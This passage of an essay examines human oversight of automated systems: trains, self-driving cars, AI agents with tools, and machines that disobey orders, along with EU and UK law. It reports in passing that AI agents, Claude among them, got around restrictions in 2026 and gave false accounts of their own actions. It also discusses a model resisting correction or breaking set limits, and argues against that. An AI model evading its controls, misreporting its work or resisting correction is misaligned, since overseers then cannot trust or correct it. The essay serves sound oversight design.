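An unattended metro train does well on both conditions. The most important reason it should respond to is that nobody should be run over, and it brakes when something falls in front of it. Its needless stops don't count against it, because the definition requires only reasonable reliability. The engineer who wrote the braking rule knew what the sensors could detect and that she would be accountable for the rule. A controller who restarts the train after an alarm is also responsible, unless her managers never explained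 what the alarm means.

An AI agent that collects a firm's debts has more trouble with tracking and tracing. The office manager wants the money, but she wouldn't send a final demand to a woman whose husband died last week. Tracking requires the agent to respond to such reasons, which somebody could check by adding a death notice to a customer's file and seeing whether the agent's letter changes. Tracing is harder, because it requires someone who both understands the agent's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The company that trained the model knows roughly how often it misreads a file, but has never heard of this firm and thinks the firm is responsible for the letters. The manager accepts that responsibility, but mistakenly believes that the agent reads files as carefully as her old bookkeeper did. So neither of them meets the condition, even without meaning any harm. Santoni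 de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in an army whose programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while its commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used for evil. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and that control is why he is guilty. The definition also does not specify whose reasons count. For cars, the two philosophers suggest counting the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not an individual driver's private interpretation of them.

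### What watching a machine does to people

Companies often try to meet the standard by assigning a person to monitor the system. This works only if the person can do so effectively, and much evidence suggests that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail.

The driver of a GoA2 train mostly watches while the train drives itself. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, reviewed how this affects drivers for Europe's rail research programme. Drivers with little to do get bored and tired, and they notice less. They also lose the skills they need when the automation fails, so automation can prevent many small errors but make a rare, serious one more likely. Some drivers come to trust the system too much, which contributed, along with software limitations, to a derailment on the Bucharest metro in 2019. Others trust it too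 little and take over because they can't tell what the train is about to do. The Dutch operator NS found a serious enough problem in its simulator that railways may have to restrict automatic driving to set periods. Dressler and colleagues mention boredom as a risk on stretches longer than ten minutes.

Their own experiment took place in a simulation centre in Utrecht, with twenty-six staff. On each of seven days, a driver and a traffic-control team worked through a delay and then a disruption, first with today's trains and later with every train running at GoA2. Average workload rose from 3.0 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The drivers' ratings hardly changed. The extra work fell on the controllers, partly because delays that traffic controllers used to absorb locally now required someone to replan the train's path. Practice can't explain the increase, because the staff already knew the scenarios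 when they started the GoA2 runs and said that this made them easier, but faults in the simulator might. Trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5, which may have been reasonable, since the system was unfinished.

The experiment simulated no emergencies and didn't measure attention, so the evidence against relying on a bored driver comes from the older studies and accidents. But the experiment does suggest that automating one person's job can make more work for somebody else. A few of the drivers also asked for a display that shows when the system will brake, and pointed out that they could still be blamed for its mistakes.

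Researchers can measure over-trust by deliberately including errors in an AI system's advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms and showed them grades that an AI system had supposedly suggested, some of which were wrong. The radiologists could see each image and were free to disagree with the suggestion. The least experienced graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

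People also learn to ignore warnings that are usually irrelevant. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts in their prescribing software. Many of those overrides were correct, which is how the habit forms. Likewise, an office worker who has approved 500 harmless emails from an AI agent may approve a harmful one because it looks just like the others.

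A design that relies on a person's attention should use it sparingly, because most people can judge a few difficult cases well but hardly anyone can watch a reliable machine closely for eight hours. Dressler and colleagues prefer the term "usage error" to "human error", because the older term implies that the operator is at fault even when the system never suited the way people work.

### What the four cases call for

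The right arrangement depends on how much people can settle before the machine starts.

| Case | What people fix in advance | What the machine does in trouble | What people do while it runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a closed track | The track, the rules and who may go near it | Stops and waits | Investigate alarms and authorise restarts | Controllers get little practice at emergencies |
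| Driverless car | An approved operating domain | Pulls over or stops somewhere safe | Give remote help and report incidents | Many cars may need help at once |
| AI agent | Limited permissions | Stops and hands the task back | Approve irreversible acts, check logs, stop it if necessary | Approval becomes a habit |
| Machine acting on its own moral judgment | Which orders it may refuse, and that it may not resist correction | Refuses and explains why | Hear the objection, then correct it or change the order | Nobody can yet check its values reliably |

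### A closed track

A driverless metro (GoA4) needs the least supervision because its builders have dealt with most hazards in advance. Its controllers mainly respond to alarms and authorise restarts. This suits people better than the job of a GoA2 driver, who is fully responsible for spotting hazards but has almost nothing else to do. GoA2, an intermediate grade, may therefore be the hardest to supervise, and a railway that can close off its track may get better oversight at GoA4.

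Most main-line railways can't seal off their tracks. Their operators can limit how long a driver runs the train automatically and make sure she drives by hand often enough to stay good at it. Controllers need practice too, since they may face a tunnel fire only once in a career.

In a survey of 519 Europeans, Dressler and colleagues found strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3 trains but much less of GoA4, partly because people worried about having no staff on board. An intercom that someone answers immediately is part of the safety design, because frightened passengers may force the doors and walk onto the track.

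### A public road

A regulator can't seal off a city, but before it approves an operating domain for a self-driving car, it can require the company to show that the car ends its trips safely when something breaks. Sometimes the city can change the road instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't yet deal safely with cyclists.

Remote help fell behind during San Francisco's power cut, and such peaks are hard to staff for. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once every ten hours and each request takes a minute to answer. That comes to 100 minutes of work an hour, which two people could just manage. If a power cut makes every car request help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. It won't keep the other 98 on standby, so the cars need a fallback that works when nobody answers, such as clearing the junction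 before they stop.

The GoA2 problem is worse in Level 3 cars, because at 110 km/h the car travels about 300 m in the ten seconds the driver might need to put down her book and understand what is happening on the road.

Incident reports should cover near misses and broken traffic rules as well as crashes, and companies should publish their mileage with them.

### An AI agent with tools

The software around an AI agent can limit what it does by refusing to carry out its commands. An agent that handles invoices needs to read the accounts and draft letters, but it doesn't need to change customers' bank details, delete records or edit its own permissions. Designers should put these limits where the agent can't alter them. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions depends on how the agent interprets them, and several agents in 2026 got around restrictions.

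Human approval should be reserved for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in a thousand would do serious harm, which is about one per working week. A person who reviews every action sees 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. If all the harmful actions are among the ten a day that are irreversible, she can review only those. She should then refuse about one request in 50, and she has 20 times as long to consider each. This works only if the actions are sorted correctly. For example, a letter to a widow might be classed as routine text even though the firm can't take it back once it is sent.

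A firm can also test whether the people who approve an AI system's actions are paying attention. Airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to measure how many they miss. A firm could similarly insert an occasional fake request for a clearly unacceptable action and record how often its approvers let one through.

Logs let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did. The surrounding software should write them rather than the agent, since agents have given false accounts of their own actions. Somebody also has to be able to stop the agent without leaving its work in a inconsistent state. If it halts after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, the firm may pay twice. At the highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels, the user's only control is an off-switch, so oversight depends on monitoring that alerts her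 in time to use it.

### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by six ExxonMobil employees, proposes that companies grade what an AI agent can do separately from what they allow it to do. A hospital may similarly judge a junior doctor fully able to perform an operation and still require a consultant's permission.

| Permission | What the agent may do | What people do | Capability it needs |
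|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out one small task when called | Run the work and correct errors directly | C1, a tool |
| A2, "instructions on" | Recommend | Decide, and carry out every action | C2, an adviser |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out tasks with several steps | Supervise, approve or reverse | C3, a junior operator |
| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal, including by irreversible acts | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions | C4, a senior operator |
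| A5, "mind off" | Run an operation within set policies | Set the policies | C5, a plant manager |

An assessor grades the agent's capability first, which sets the highest permission it could have. The company then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering how much damage the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, the agent gets a lower permission. If it is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the agent.

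ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level below what they could do. One repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4, since when asked to "find and fix data gaps" it can locate a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair. But a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so the system runs at A3 and a person approves the consequential steps. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, using some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because its conclusions are hard to check and a mistake about the size of equipment at the bottom of a well is hard to undo.

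The separation is sensible, and it lets a company change an agent's freedom without reassessing its abilities. Zheng and colleagues give no figures on whether either system has had fewer accidents as a result. They also leave the hardest step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to each company's existing procedure. A2 is safe only if the engineers catch bad advice. The radiologists also received only advice, and many followed it when it was wrong.

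A permission also has to be enforceable. If a C4 agent gets around the software that restricts it to A2, its capability determines how much damage it can do. The gap between the two grades therefore measures how much a company relies on its safeguards, and a company that keeps a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy should test those safeguards hardest.

### Autonomy certificates

Zheng and colleagues' scheme works inside one company, so other firms and agents cannot check what an agent is permitted to do. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. An outside body would issue it, perhaps a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company.

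The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or send the agent back. Since a new tool can change how an agent behaves, the certificate would cover only one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to apply again, though the review might be faster for small changes. Other software could check the certificate before working with the agent.

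Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, it tries again with a user giving approvals, as at level 4. The user helps a little more in each round until the agent succeeds.

This test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent may need help because its designers made it wait for approval, or because it is bad at the job. An agent of the second kind could be rated level 2 and still send emails all day without asking anyone. A better test would count how often an agent takes a step that its level reserves for the user.

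Even then, it is hard to prove that an agent operates no higher than its certified level. If an agent oversteps once in 1,000 tasks, a certifier who runs 100 tests will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. The agent would have to pass roughly 3,000 tests without overstepping for the certifier to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and that assumes it behaves the same way outside the test. A certificate would still be worth having, because the developer would have to state in writing what its agent isn't supposed to do. But it wouldn't measure how much harm the agent could do at its level. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

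### A machine that refuses

All these arrangements assume that the person giving orders should make the final decision. A machine with its own moral judgment might disagree with that person. Guide dogs are a good precedent for letting it refuse, because trainers teach them to disobey when a blind handler tells them to walk into traffic.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, thinks AI systems should learn to do the same. The model, which Mirsky developed with Peter Stone, has five steps:

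1. The machine has a standing objective, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants now, perhaps to reach the chemist's.
3. It infers how she means to get there.
4. It checks whether that plan conflicts with either objective.
5. If there is a conflict, it asks a question, proposes another plan or, if necessary, overrides the order.

The third step lets a guide robot do more than veto dangerous commands. Even if the next left turn is safe, the robot could recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage and suggest another route before turning.

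What counts as disobedience depends on the machine's autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner may refuse to continue because a small animal is in its path. A surgical robot may pause a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding. A warehouse robot that works by itself may break out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At the highest level of autonomy, a machine that runs a whole farm might reject its mission and grow something else.

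The dog and the vacuum cleaner only refuse, but the warehouse robot acts against a limit that people set. That difference matters a great deal, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that disobeying prevents harm *b* if the machine is right and causes harm *c* if it is wrong, and that it is right with probability *p*. On average, disobeying does more good than harm if

pb > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c)

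A guide dog that wrongly refuses to cross a road delays its handler by a few seconds, while one that rightly refuses saves her life. If the benefit of being right is 99 times the harm of being wrong, the dog should refuse even when it has only slightly more than a 1% chance of being right. For a robot that carries explosives out through a crowded yard, the ratio could be reversed, and it would need to be more than 99% sure it was right. Refusing isn't always the cautious choice, since a train that refuses to leave a burning tunnel could kill everyone aboard, but stopping is usually easier to correct than acting.

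Mirsky recognises that if a machine can override its orders for a good cause, people could manipulate it by inventing one. They already trick language models by wrapping harmful requests in stories. The machine would need a further layer of protection so that nobody could use its ability to disobey to bypass its own safeguards. Mirsky would start with settings where the machine and the people share the same goals, set clear limits on what it may do, and leave ultimate control with human designers.

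Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants its model to have, and it distinguishes refusing from resisting. Claude may decline to help with something it judges wrong and may say why, like a conscientious objector. But it is not supposed to lie, sabotage work or escape monitoring to stop the people legitimately responsible for it from correcting, retraining or shutting it down. During the present stage of AI development, this restriction takes priority over Claude's wider ethical judgment.

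The argument for the rule is that nobody can yet check a model's values well enough to rely on them. Training might leave a model with a mistaken value, and the model could be as confident in that value as in its others. If a model with good values accepts correction, the outcome is worse only in the few cases where the model was right and the people correcting it were wrong. If a model with bad values accepts correction, people can fix it. If it resists, it could do damage that nobody can stop, and every copy of it might do the same thing at once.

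One objection to human correction of AI models is that the people doing it may be wrong or malicious. Suppose a company orders a model to destroy evidence that its product is poisoning customers. Anthropic's constitution allows the model to refuse. If the company then retrains the model to be more obliging, the model may object but may not deceive anyone to prevent the retraining, even if that would save lives. Anthropic accepts this drawback. Because Anthropic also does the correcting, it has an interest in the rule, and outsiders need some way to check how it uses that power.

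A deeper objection is that a machine that always accepts correction isn't acting on its own moral judgment. But a person can have moral reasons for accepting a check on herself. A surgeon who is certain she has removed every swab still stops when a nurse's count is one short, because she knows that surgeons who felt certain have been wrong before. A machine could accept correction for the same reason. If it did so only because of its training, though, Gudmunsen would say the judgment was Anthropic's.

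The rule seems right for now, mainly because people can verify so little about a model's values. That reason will weaken if researchers learn to examine those values directly, and Anthropic says it expects to give models more freedom as trust grows. Writing the rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Claude worked around restrictions in several of the incidents of 2026, months after the constitution came out, so a company still needs limits that work even when the model's judgment fails.

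### The law in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. According to INNOQ's *Article 14*, makers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and stop it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

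That last duty is odd, because the radiologists would probably have said they knew computers make mistakes. A warning in the manual also won't help someone who has 30 seconds for each decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law concentrates on the system's provider and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market when the duties start for it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

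Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars or main-line trains. They have their own safety laws, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The driverless metro is largely outside the Act, because the main European law on rail systems doesn't cover metros and software that simply follows rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI. Whether an AI agent is high-risk depends on its job. One that reminds a widow about an unpaid bill probably isn't, but one that decides whether she is creditworthy is.

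Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers only vehicles and is much more definite about who is responsible for them. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. Every authorised vehicle must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping it up to standard. If there is nobody aboard to take over, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

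Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false safety information. Inspectors can investigate incidents, as they do for trains and aircraft, to prevent future ones rather than to assign blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

The Act meets the tracing condition better than Article 14 does, because it requires a responsible company to be identified before the car moves. Prosecutors also can't charge the person in the driving seat for the way the car drives itself. That protection ends if the car prompts them to take over and they don't do so in time, so the law still depends on how quickly a person can resume driving.
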